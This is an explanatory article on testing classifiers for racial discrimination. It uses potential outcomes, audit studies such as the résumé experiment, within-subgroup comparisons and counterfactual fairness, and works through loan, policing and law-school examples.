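# Testing classifiers for racial discrimination by hypothetically randomising race within covariate-matched sub-groups

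## What an audit for racial discrimination in a classifier compares

A classifier is a model that turns recorded facts about a person into a decision or a score. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, employers use them to screen job applicants, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. An audit for racial discrimination examines whether a person would have received a different result if her race had been different and everything else on her file had stayed the same. An auditor cannot test this directly, because nobody can change a person's race. Some audits therefore use a thought experiment. The auditor forms sub-groups of people who match on the other recorded variables, then treats race within each sub-group as if it had been assigned at random.

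Suppose a bank uses a classifier to approve or refuse loans. Race is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. The other recorded variables, such as income, existing debt and credit score, are the covariates. If the classifier approves 65% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, the raw gap is 15 percentage points. This gap does not necessarily measure discrimination. The table shows two different ways it could arise, using invented figures and credit score as the only covariate.

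| Situation | Applicants | Share with a high score | Approved, high score | Approved, low score | Approved, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores differ | White | 70% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Scores differ | Black | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Treatment differs | White | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Treatment differs | Black | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |

Where scores differ, an applicant with a high score has the same chance of approval whatever her race, and the gap arises entirely because a smaller share of Black applicants have high scores. Where treatment differs, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, but the model's approval rate for Black applicants is 15 percentage points lower at each score level. An auditor who sees only the last column cannot tell the two cases apart.

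In real data, a raw gap between groups can disappear within sub-groups. The standard example concerns sex. In 1973 Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants and 34% of its female applicants, yet acceptance rates within departments were about the same for both (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). A raw gap of zero can also mislead, by hiding differences within sub-groups. Makhlouf and colleagues construct an example in which a system dismisses 5.8% of teachers whose pupils began the year at a low level and 5.8% of those whose pupils began at a high level. In rich neighbourhoods, however, the rates are 25% and 6.75%. Few teachers there have low-level classes, so their high dismissal rate has little effect on the overall rate. With rich and poor neighbourhoods weighted equally for both sets of teachers, the dismissal rates are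 about 13% and 4.4%.

Equalising approval rates across groups, known as demographic parity, would close the raw gap, but it is a different goal from making race irrelevant to the decision. In the situation where scores differ, the bank could reach parity by approving 95% of Black applicants with high scores and 45% of those with low scores. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 65%, but two applicants with the same score and different race would face approval rates 15 points apart, where before there was no difference. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also object that a lender can satisfy parity while accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that if default rates differ between the groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor of who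 will default.

The raw gap still matters. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) defines a bias as an unjustified direct effect and a disparity as a causal effect that passes through at least one bias. Suppose an insurer uses ZIP codes and never looks at race. If racial bias has shaped who lives where, there is a racial disparity in who gets insurance, and on this account the outcome is unfair with respect to race even if the use of ZIP codes is justified. An audit that compares similar applicants could clear the insurer of using race even though the outcome is still unfair.

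### One decision observed, one missing

A claim that race made a difference to a decision compares the decision that was made with the one that would have been made if the person's race had been different. Statisticians call the decisions that a case would receive under each value of race its potential outcomes. For a loan applicant, let Y(Black) be 1 if the model would approve her with her race recorded as Black and 0 if it would refuse her, and let Y(white) be the same with her race recorded as white. The effect of race on her case is Y(Black) − Y(white). An effect of −1 means that the model would approve her if her race were recorded as white but refuse her if it were recorded as Black.

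In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is that no one can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, or therefore the effect. A Black applicant's file shows Y(Black) but not Y(white), and no further data about her can supply the missing outcome.

What the bank's records do supply is the average of Y(Black) among Black applicants and the average of Y(white) among white applicants. The raw gap is the difference between these averages, and a little algebra splits it in two:

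raw gap = average effect of race among Black applicants + [average Y(white) among Black applicants − average Y(white) among white applicants]

The term in brackets is the difference that would remain if every file were marked white. In the table, it accounts for the whole 15-point gap where scores differ. Where treatment differs, it is zero, provided the applicants at each score are otherwise alike, and the whole gap is an effect of race. Holland calls the raw difference a "prima facie causal effect", which is apt because it may not be an effect of race at all.

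Random assignment, such as by coin toss, makes the condition each unit receives independent of everything about the unit, including its potential outcomes. The units in one condition are therefore, on average, like those in the other. The difference between the two observed averages then estimates the average effect, accurately if there are many units, but the effect on each individual unit remains unknown.

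### The résumé experiment

Holland himself denied that race could be a cause in this sense, because he required that each unit could have been exposed to either condition. Experimenters have mostly avoided this problem by changing what a decision-maker sees. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested whether employers treat Black and white applicants differently. They argued that survey data could not answer this question, because employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, and two workers who look alike in a survey may look quite different to the person hiring. So they invented applicants and assigned their names at random.

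The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were much more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are much more frequent among African-Americans but which many people do not associate with them. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and the researchers randomly gave one of each pair an African-American-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name.

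Of the 2,435 résumés with white names, 9.65% received a callback for an interview, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. Résumés with white names therefore received about 50% more callbacks, and the difference of 3.20 percentage points is far too large to attribute to chance.

This comparison is fair, unlike the bank's raw gap, because the lottery made the two sets of résumés comparable. The four résumés sent to each employer differed in more than the name, but average experience was 7.86 years under white names and 7.83 under African-American names, and 72% of each set listed a college degree. Unlike a survey, the lottery also balanced, on average, whatever nobody had thought to measure.

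The result is still an average, so it cannot show that a particular employer discriminated. Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted by advertisement, and found that about 83% of employers called nobody back, 8.4% favoured the white names and 3.5% favoured the African-American ones. Any one employer in the 8.4% may have favoured the white name because it was on the better résumé. The gap in callback rates also varied around the average, from 2.3 percentage points among weaker résumés to 4.1 among stronger ones, so a better résumé helped white applicants much more.

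The experiment has limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. They measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. They varied names, which some employers may not have noticed. Others may have read the names as a sign of social class, though callback rates for particular names bore little relation to the education of mothers who chose them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Testing discrimination in practice*, regard the experiment as a test of blindness, that is, of whether the decision-maker directly uses the sensitive attribute. They think it likely understates how much morally irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks, because the two sets of résumés had comparable neighbourhoods, while real applicants' neighbourhoods often differ.

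Social scientists call experiments of this type audit studies. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Levy and Barocas, 2021) explains that if a decision-maker treats two candidates differently and they differ only in race, only race can explain the difference in treatment. This reasoning is close to what US law calls disparate treatment and to the "but-for" test that the US Supreme Court applied to sex discrimination in 2020. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Court's description of that test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The quantity of interest is the all-else-equal contrast, the difference in decision when race changes and every covariate stays fixed. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) shows that the same randomisation can also recover several other effects of race.

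### Race, credit score and decision as a causal model

Potential outcomes leave out how race and credit score come to go together. A structural causal model puts this in. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how that variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors. For the bank, three variables will do. An arrow runs from race to credit score, another from credit score to decision, and a third directly from race to decision:

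credit score = f(race, background factors)

decision = g(race, credit score)

To intervene on race, one sets it to a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on it. The credit score then changes too, because race appears in its equation. If one also fixes the credit score, race can affect the decision only through the direct arrow, and the result is the all-else-equal contrast. Counterfactual fairness, the condition that Kusner and co-authors proposed, lets the score change with race. The two can therefore disagree. In the table's situation where scores differ, the direct arrow is missing, yet a change of race could still alter a decision through the score. Makhlouf and colleagues describe structural models and potential outcomes as formally equivalent, with structural models more convenient for tracing pathways and potential outcomes for effects on individuals.

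Group measures of fairness compare rates between races. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for each race. Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires the same approval rate for each race among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. A perfect predictor of repayment always satisfies equalised odds but can violate demographic parity. An auditor needs only race, decision and (for equalised odds) repayment to compute either measure, but Hardt and colleagues prove that no test using only such data can distinguish certain causal structures that people would judge quite differently. A counterfactual measure compares an applicant with herself under another race, which requires assumptions that group measures do not.

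### What the auditor has to work with

How an auditor can make the comparison depends on her access. The best case is a model she can query. Holland remarks that the Fundamental Problem hardly seems to apply to a light switch, since one can flick it up and down and watch the lamp, provided that the lamp behaves the same way each time and the first flick does not affect the second. A fixed classifier meets these conditions better than any recruiter. The auditor submits a file, changes the entry for race, submits it again, and observes both potential outcomes. If race is not among the inputs, there is no entry to change, but the model may still be able to reconstruct race from other inputs. Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness" for this reason. A covariate that carries information about race in this way is a proxy.

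Often the auditor has only a record of the model's inputs and decisions. Each applicant appears in it once, under one race, so the potential outcome under another race can't be observed. Random assignment is often not a plausible option in fairness work, as *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) observes, so the usual evidence is observational. The auditor has to estimate the missing outcomes by matching applicants of different races who have the same covariates. She is still better placed than someone studying human decisions, at least if the record is complete, because a model can use nothing beyond its inputs.

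An auditor who has only the past human decisions used as training labels has even less direct evidence about the classifier. She can examine whether the people who made those decisions treated like cases alike. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, did this for prosecutors' charging decisions in about 20,000 felony arrests. They note that the comparison would fail if prosecutors relied on, say, witness statements that the analyst never saw and that were more common in one group's cases. The findings of such a study are about the prosecutors, but they bear on a classifier trained on those decisions because training treats the decisions as ground truth. A model that reproduces discriminatory decisions will therefore look accurate by the standard evaluation methods, as Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*.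 Discrimination in the labels is a strong reason to suspect the model, but the auditor needs the model's own decisions to determine whether it learned to discriminate.

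## What it means to randomise race hypothetically

An auditor who works from records of real applicants has to imagine assigning race by lottery, and many statisticians deny that this makes sense. Holland, using Donald Rubin's model of causation, denied that race could be a cause. He summed up his reason in a motto he had coined with Rubin, "no causation without manipulation". On this view, the manipulation may be impractical or unethical, but one must be able to say what it would do to a unit (here, an applicant), and the unit must still be the same unit afterwards.

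Holland compares three explanations of why a student did well in an exam. If she did well because her teacher coached her, she would have done worse without the coaching, which the teacher could have withheld. If she did well because she studied, the case is less clear, since an experimenter who stopped her from studying would no longer be testing her own choice to study. Holland thinks the third explanation, that she did well because she is a woman, is not causal and means only that women did better than men. Sex and race are attributes, and in his view an attribute can change only if the person becomes a different unit. A Black applicant would then have no Y(white), and the formula that splits the raw gap into an effect of race and a remainder would be meaningless.

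Timing is also a problem, because an analyst can safely hold fixed only variables whose values are set before the treatment. *Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) gives the example of the comedian Eddie Murphy. If race is a treatment that begins at birth, then his education, class, speech and humour all come after it, and nobody can separate his being Black from the rest of his life. A loan applicant's income, debt and credit score would likewise be consequences of the treatment, so an auditor who matched on them would remove part of the effect she wanted to measure.

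Some scholars reject the motto. They hold that a variable can be a cause even if nobody can change it in practice, and they define the effect of race by an imagined intervention that sets race to a given value. An auditor who takes this view still has to say when the intervention happens, because its timing determines which covariates she may match on.

### Perceived race as the treatment

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, answer both objections by making the decision-maker, rather than the applicant, the unit of the experiment. The treatment is the race that the decision-maker perceives, which the résumé experiment manipulated through names. It happens when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race. The applicant's education and work history precede that moment, so the analyst may hold them fixed.

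Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that this has become the dominant way to define an effect of race, though they argue that perceiving race often cannot be separated from perceiving other relevant facts about a person. Kohler-Hausmann prefers the term "signalled race", because an experimenter controls the signal but not how the recruiter interprets it.

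The account requires an identifiable decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, accepts a jury in a capital case or a firm facing a discrimination suit, but not "the public" or all employers in the United States, because for these groups there is no sensible moment at which the treatment happens. He concludes that this method cannot be used to study the effect of a candidate's race on an election. A bank's classifier is an easier case than any of these because it is a single system and each file reaches it at a definite time.

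The account also has a moral condition. Greiner and Rubin, as Kohler-Hausmann quotes them, say that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner notes that we do not typically hold an employer responsible for discrimination that left some applicants with less education, so a study of its hiring can take education as given. Greiner's other example is a university that might say it spends less on women's teams because its female students are less interested in sport. Even if this is true, earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interests, and we may want the university to counteract it. An analyst who agrees cannot hold interest in sport fixed, so she has fewer covariates to match on. This makes it harder to defend ignorability, the assumption that race is unrelated to potential outcomes among people with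 the same covariates.

The timing can matter in court. In a case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, the government's expert analysed 20,059 forms to estimate how being Latino affected what happened after a stop. The judge found the analysis inadequate, partly because it lacked information such as how drivers behaved towards the officer. Kohler-Hausmann points out that, on Greiner and Rubin's account, controlling for this information is dangerous. The officer has already perceived the driver's race when this behaviour occurs, and may treat the driver differently because of it or record "furtive" behaviour to justify a decision afterwards.

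### Arrest, charge and the second-stage effect

Many decisions follow earlier ones in which people may have discriminated. Gaebler and colleagues consider a police officer who decides whether to arrest someone and a prosecutor who then reads the officer's incident report and decides whether to press charges. A researcher has the reports on people whom officers arrested, but no data on those they let go. Critics argue that this ruins the comparison, because race, the treatment, may have influenced who was arrested and therefore whom the researcher studies.

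Gaebler and colleagues reply that there are two treatments, the officer's perception of race and the prosecutor's. The arrest comes after the first and before the second, so it is post-treatment in a study of the officer but pre-treatment in a study of the prosecutor. The same is true of everything in the incident report. An officer may have written a harsher account because the suspect was Black, but that account was already written when the file reached the prosecutor. One can imagine an experimenter intercepting the file at that point, replacing "white" with "Black" and leaving the rest unchanged.

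Let M = 1 if the officer arrests the person. Let Y(b) be 1 if the prosecutor would press charges on perceiving the person as Black, and 0 otherwise, and define Y(w) likewise for white. The second-stage effect is

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

where E denotes an average and the bar restricts it to people whom officers actually arrested. The total effect instead covers everyone who was at risk of arrest, and it changes the race that both officials perceive:

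E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

Here M(b) is the officer's decision if he perceives the person as Black, and Y(b, M(b)) is the resulting charging decision if the prosecutor also perceives the person as Black. A person the officer does not arrest cannot be charged, so discrimination in arrests contributes to the total effect even if the prosecutor does not discriminate.

An invented example shows how much the second-stage and total effects can differ. Officers encounter 900 white people and 100 Black people. In each group, officers would arrest 20% only if they perceived them as Black, 10% only if they perceived them as white, and the remaining 70% in neither case. They therefore arrest 20 Black people and 90 white people. Prosecutors then charge a random half of the arrestees, so the second-stage effect is zero. The total effect is 5 percentage points, because 10% of people would face charges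 if both officials perceived them as Black, and 5% if both perceived them as white.

The second-stage effect is easily confused with the effect of changing the same people's race before the arrest. In the example, all 90 white arrestees would have gone free if officers had perceived them as Black, which would have spared 45 of them a charge. The 20 Black arrestees would have gone free if perceived as white, which would have spared 10 of them a charge. The average effect of being Black among the 110 arrestees is then (10 − 45)/110, or about −32 percentage points, as if being Black protected people from prosecution. It would still be −30 points if prosecutors charged 60% of the arrestees they perceived as Black. This reversal is mathematically possible, but it requires officers to arrest some people only because they are white, which may be rare. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying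 racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) shows that this average effect can be negative even when police discriminate against minorities both in whom they stop and in the force they then use.

To estimate a total effect, a researcher needs some information about the people police encounter but do not stop. Zhao and colleagues work with ratios, which require less of it. They divide the rate of force among stopped minority civilians by the rate among stopped white civilians, then multiply the result by a correction for who gets stopped. If minorities make up 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, the odds are 4 to 1 among stops and 1 to 3 among encounters, and dividing the first by the second gives a correction of 12. In New York's stop-and-frisk records, they find that a comparison without the correction may understate the effect of race on the risk of police violence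 by a factor of 10 or more. The exact figure is uncertain because they had no direct data on encounters and approximated them from surveys.

Whether an effect of race is a total effect or a second-stage effect depends on when the process is taken to start. The combined effect of race on arrest and charge is a total effect if the process starts when an officer decides whether to arrest someone he has stopped. It is a second-stage effect among people who were stopped if the process starts earlier, when the officer decides whom to stop. Gaebler and colleagues see no natural starting point, not even birth, since the race of a child's parents may already have had an effect. In practice, an analyst chooses the sequence of events for which she wants to hold someone accountable.

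### The classifier as the decision-maker

In the hypothetical lottery for a classifier, a clerk intercepts each file just before it reaches the model, draws the race entry by lot and leaves every other entry unchanged. The treatment is the value in the race field. If f is the classifier and x is its other inputs, an applicant's potential outcomes are f(x, b) and f(x, w). The quantity of interest is the second-stage effect, the average of f(x, b) − f(x, w) over the applicants whose files reached the model. This average excludes anyone whom a branch employee discouraged from applying.

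A human reader may perceive a different race from the one recorded in a file. Leavitt distinguishes studies that treat race as a feature of what the decision-maker encounters, whether or not she notices it, from studies that treat race as the interpretation she forms. An audit of a classifier can be the first kind of study. The treatment is then the entry in the race field, so the auditor does not need a theory of what the model perceives.

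A covariate is pre-treatment if its value is fixed before the clerk draws the race entry. An applicant's credit score is pre-treatment even if past discrimination lowered it, but a variable that the bank's software computes from the race field is not. For example, if the software fills in missing incomes with the average for the applicant's race, changing the race field also changes the income. The auditor must then decide whether that step is part of the classifier.

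The auditor must also decide whether she is auditing the model or the bank. Suppose a loan officer interviews each applicant and enters a rating for reliability, which the model uses. The rating is pre-treatment for the model but post-treatment for the bank, because the loan officer had already perceived the applicant's race when entering it. An auditor who matches on the rating could correctly find that the model makes no use of race, even though the bank discriminates through the interview.

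Many classifiers have no race field, so f(x, b) and f(x, w) are the same by definition. The auditor then has to choose an input associated with race as the treatment, such as the applicant's name or ZIP code, and that input can no longer be one of the covariates in x. Whether its effect counts as an effect of race is disputed. Mossé and colleagues describe two proposals. In the first, race has several constituents, and it is discrimination if any of them causes worse treatment. In the second, the relevant causes are signals of race. They think neither proposal solves the underlying problem of isolating race in a causal model.

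### Why ignorability holds when the auditor has every input

In most observational studies, ignorability is an assumption that the data cannot confirm. For a fixed classifier whose inputs the auditor knows in full, it follows from what a classifier is. Take all the applicants who share the same covariates x. Each of them has the same two potential outcomes, f(x, b) and f(x, w). Since these do not vary within the group, they cannot be related to race within the group. Formally,

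Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

which says that, among files that reached the model and have the same covariates X, the potential outcome under each race z is independent of the recorded race Z. Gaebler and colleagues call this condition subset ignorability. If both races also occur at every covariate profile, a condition known as overlap, they prove that comparing decisions within sub-groups and averaging the differences recovers the second-stage effect.

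It doesn't matter how the Black and white applicants in a sub-group came to have the same covariates. They may differ in wealth, ambition or family history, but these differences can affect the decision only by changing an input. The auditor learns more than she usually would from a randomised experiment, because the decision a white applicant receives is exactly the one a Black applicant with the same covariates would have received if recorded as white. If the classifier also uses a random number, for example to settle borderline cases, and that number is unrelated to race, this is true only on average.

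Gaebler and colleagues describe a similar case in a stylised version of their example, where the prosecutor sees only the arrestee's documented race, criminal record and incident report, so nothing else can affect the charge. A researcher with all three can measure discrimination by this prosecutor without knowing what led to the arrests. But real prosecutors differ from one another. If stricter ones handle a disproportionate share of Black arrestees' cases, ignorability can fail even for a researcher who has the complete case files.

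It can also fail for a classifier if the auditor has only some of the inputs. Suppose a model ignores race and approves only applicants with a high credit score and low debt. The auditor has the scores but not the debts. Among applicants with high scores, 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants have low debt. She will find approval rates of 80% and 60% in a sub-group that looks matched, although changing the race on a file would never change a decision. A missing input distorts the comparison only if it both affects the decision and differs between the races within the sub-group.

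An auditor may lack an input without realising it, because the bank's software can round or replace the values on the application form before the model receives them. She needs the values the model received, and she also needs to know which version of the model scored each applicant. If the bank retrained its model in June and a larger share of applicants after June were Black, comparing all applicants together would mix the effect of race with the difference between the two versions. She should then compare only applicants scored by the same version.

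### No interference and a single version of each treatment

Writing an applicant's outcomes as f(x, b) and f(x, w) requires two further assumptions, which statisticians together call the "stable unit treatment value assumption". The first, no interference, is that the outcome for one file does not depend on the race recorded in another. The second is that each value of the treatment has only one version, so "recorded as Black" means the same thing for everyone.

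Interference arises when places are limited. Suppose a bank can fund only one more loan, and two applicants, Ann and Beth, have identical covariates. The model adds a point to the score of any applicant recorded as white, and the loan goes to the applicant with the higher score, with a coin toss if they tie. Ann is recorded as Black and Beth as white, so Beth gets the loan. If only Ann's entry changes to white, she has a one-in-two chance. If the two entries are swapped, Ann is certain to get the loan. Ann therefore has no single Y(white), because her outcome when recorded as white depends on Beth's entry.

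The auditor can avoid this by taking the score as the outcome, since the model scores each file separately, or by holding the cut-off fixed. Neither will work if the bank turns scores into ranks before she receives them. With thousands of applicants, changing one entry would barely move the cut-off, but changing a large share of the entries at once could move it a good deal. Leavitt notes that interference can also arise with human decision-makers, because a prosecutor's response to one file may depend on the others she has read.

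The single-version assumption is doubtful for people, too. Greiner and Rubin's account requires that the source of the perception make no difference, but a recruiter who learns an applicant's race from a name may respond differently from one who learns it over a long interview. This problem does not arise for a classifier that receives only the word "Black" in a field, because its output cannot depend on how the word got there. It does arise if the auditor's record of race is not the one that the model used.

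Suppose a bank's software infers race from names and addresses and passes the result to the model, while the auditor has the race that applicants reported themselves. At some covariate profile, the model gives a score of 0.60 to files marked Black and 0.75 to files marked white, a difference of 0.15. The software infers the wrong race for 20% of each self-reported group. Applicants who report that they are Black then average 0.63, and those who report that they are white average 0.72. The auditor finds a difference of 0.09, which understates the size of the race field's effect, f(x, b) − f(x, w), by two fifths. Her figure may still fairly describe how applicants who report different races fare at that profile.

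A model that reads the text of an application may score the same file differently under the names Lakisha and Jamal, so "a Black name" does not define a single potential outcome. An auditor who uses names as the treatment can list them in advance and average over them, but she then estimates the average effect of the names on that list.

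## Changing race alone or letting its effects follow

When the clerk in the hypothetical lottery changes the race on a file, the credit score stays the same. But race may have affected that score, for example through the jobs open to the applicant. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a condition that accounts for this by comparing the prediction an applicant receives with the one she would have received if she had been of another race and all the consequences had followed.

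### The definition and its three steps

A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the sensitive attribute, a is the applicant's actual race and a′ is another race. X is the set of covariates, and x is their values on her file. Ŷ is the prediction, and y is any value it could take. U is the set of background factors, which help determine the covariates but are not caused by any observed variable. The subscript A←a′ marks an intervention that sets race to a′. The evidence about the applicant appears after the bar and is the same on both sides because they concern the same person.

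The values x serve only as evidence about U. On the right-hand side, the predictor uses the covariates she would have had if her race were a′, which may differ from x.

Kusner and his co-authors take the three steps of the calculation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The auditor infers the background factors from the file (abduction), sets race to its new value (action), then recomputes the covariates and runs the predictor on them (prediction). *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. In the example, income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a background term. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his background term must be 0.2. If he had been an immigrant, his income would have been 0.7, whereas an auditor who changed only his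 nationality would have left it at 0.9. The classifier treats Bob fairly, in this sense, if it predicts the same risk of fraud at 0.7 as at 0.9.

In this example the file determines the background term exactly. In many other cases the file leaves several values possible, and abduction gives a probability for each, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

Kusner and colleagues stress that they are not comparing different people who share the same covariates. Suppose that being Black lowers an applicant's credit score by 20 points. A Black applicant and a white applicant who both score 680 then match on covariates but differ in background, because the Black applicant would have scored 700 if she had been white. A predictor based on background alone would treat her like a white applicant who scored 700, so it would give the matched pair different predictions. In their supplement,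 they show that a counterfactually fair predictor will generally give different predictions to people of different races who have the same covariates.

Many later papers nonetheless use the name for an all-else-equal test. Nguyen, Wang and Montillo (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing mixed effects deep learning improves fairness*, define counterfactual fairness by changing the sensitive attribute "while keeping all other covariates the same". Their formula has the same x on both sides and no causal model:

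P(Ŷ = y | S = s, X = x) = P(Ŷ = y | S = s′, X = x)

where S is the sensitive attribute. A survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), gives the example of a loan decision that should not depend on race or gender, "provided all other attributes remain constant". The two tests coincide if the sensitive attribute affects none of the other inputs, but *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) calls it a trivial observation that gender does affect other features. Anyone reading a reported result for "counterfactual fairness" therefore has to check the formula to find out which test the researchers ran.

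### A linear example

Let A be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and let X be the credit score. Suppose that

X = αA + U

and that the bank's model predicts the chance of repayment, in percentage points, as

prediction = βX + γA

Both equations leave out constants, which cancel in every comparison. If an auditor changes A from 0 to 1 and holds the score X fixed, the prediction changes by γ. If she lets the score change with A, X changes by α and the prediction changes by γ + αβ.

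Now let α = −20 score points, β = 0.5 percentage points per score point and γ = 0. Changing race alone has no effect, because the model does not use race. Letting its effects follow lowers the prediction by 10 percentage points, because being Black lowers an applicant's credit score by 20 points and each point lost lowers the prediction by half a percentage point. The table adds two other models that give race its own weight.

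| Weight on race (γ) | Effect of changing race alone | Effect when the score follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
| +10 | +10 | 0 |
| −5 | −5 | −15 |

The model with a weight of +10 is counterfactually fair, because the weight exactly offsets the 20 points that race took off the score. Under an all-else-equal test, however, the model would favour Black applicants by 10 percentage points. So a model can pass either test while failing the other.

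A flip test changes the race entry and nothing else. A linear model without race as an input has γ = 0 whatever its other weights, so it always passes. Nonlinear models without race as an input also always pass. For all these models, the auditor learns nothing from a pass that the list of inputs didn't already show.

Valério and colleagues show that a classifier can pass a flip test even when many of its predictions would change if race's effects on the record were included. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from court records in Broward County, Florida, using age, sex, prior convictions, juvenile offences and the severity of the charge, but not race. A flip test would therefore have changed none of the predictions. They then estimated what each defendant's record would have been if the defendant had been of a different race. When they changed white defendants to Black,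 between 26% and 42% of the predictions of no reoffending changed to predictions of reoffending. When they changed Black defendants to white, between 28% and 39% of the predictions of reoffending were reversed. These estimates assume linear causal models with no hidden common causes.

### Red cars and the lemma on non-descendants

Leaving race out of a model can even create counterfactual unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race.

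The insurer can make its price counterfactually fair by also using race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let A be 1 for members of this group, let U be aggressiveness, let R = 2A + U be a person's liking for red cars, and let expected claims be 100U. An ordinary regression of claims on both R and A gives the formula 100R − 200A, which equals 100U. The race term cancels the part of R that comes from race, so the price depends only on aggressiveness. A regression on R alone cannot separate the two reasons for liking red cars, so its price rises with A.

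Adding race to the inputs does not always work. In the other main example, a city predicts arrests from residents' race and neighbourhood. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood depend on race, and some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. Unlike in the red-car example, where race had no effect on claims, race here affects who gets arrested, and a regression on race and neighbourhood reproduces that effect.

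The descendants of race are the variables that race affects, directly or through other variables. Kusner and his co-authors prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of race. Intervening on race changes only race and its descendants, so all other variables, and anything computed from them, keep their values. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The formula 100R − 200A uses a descendant of race but is still counterfactually fair, because race's influence cancels out.

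In practice, inputs that qualify can be hard to find. If race affects every recorded feature, this approach may be impractical, as *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe three levels of modelling. At Level 1, the analyst uses only recorded variables that race does not affect. At Level 2, she assumes that an unobserved trait helps to produce the recorded variables, and predicts from her estimate of that trait. At Level 3, she assumes that each recorded variable is a fixed function of its causes plus an error term, and uses the error terms as inputs. In the linear example, she would predict from U, which she can calculate by adding 20 points to Black applicants' scores.

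### The law-school experiment

Kusner and his co-authors tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting each student's first-year average from her earlier grades and her score on the LSAT, the law-school admission test. They believed that race and sex had biased both the grades and the scores, which ruled out Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed that grades, LSAT score and first-year average all depend on race, sex and a trait they called knowledge, which is unrelated to race and sex. They estimated each student's knowledge and predicted her first-year average from it. For Level 3, they used race and sex to predict grades and LSAT score, then kept only the part of each that race and sex did not explain.

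| Model | Inputs | Typical error in first-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Unexplained parts of grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The counterfactually fair models' root mean squared errors are 5% to 6% higher than the full model's. It is hard to say how much of this is a real loss, because the target is the first-year average, which Kusner and his co-authors also consider biased.

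They also tested whether the two conventional models were counterfactually fair. They generated students from the fitted knowledge model, once with their actual race and sex and once with one of these changed, and compared each model's predictions for the two versions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, but less so for the unaware model. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on grades and LSAT scores in the fitted model.

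This test assumes the knowledge model is true, so it cannot show that grades and test scores arise as that model describes. It does show that, if they do, a model that omits race can still depend on it through those grades and scores. Kusner and his co-authors reply that researchers usually assess causal methods this way, by simulating a world in which the assumptions hold.

### Whether every effect of race should follow

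The case for letting effects follow is clearest when two applicants reach the same score from different starting points. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) discusses a law-school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, replies to critics that a counterfactually fair predictor need not treat her as an average applicant without the disability. If nobody would score lower without the disability, her counterfactual score without it is at least as high as her actual score. A predictor that rises with both scores will then rank her at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score.

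In Silva's view, a more fundamental criticism is that the disadvantage may continue after the decision. A business owner may be more likely to default because customers are prejudiced against her. Removing this effect from the prediction does not remove the risk, so a loan may leave her in debt. Silva suggests that governments or charities could bear part of the risk so that it does not fall wholly on the applicant or the bank, but he accepts that this would be difficult.

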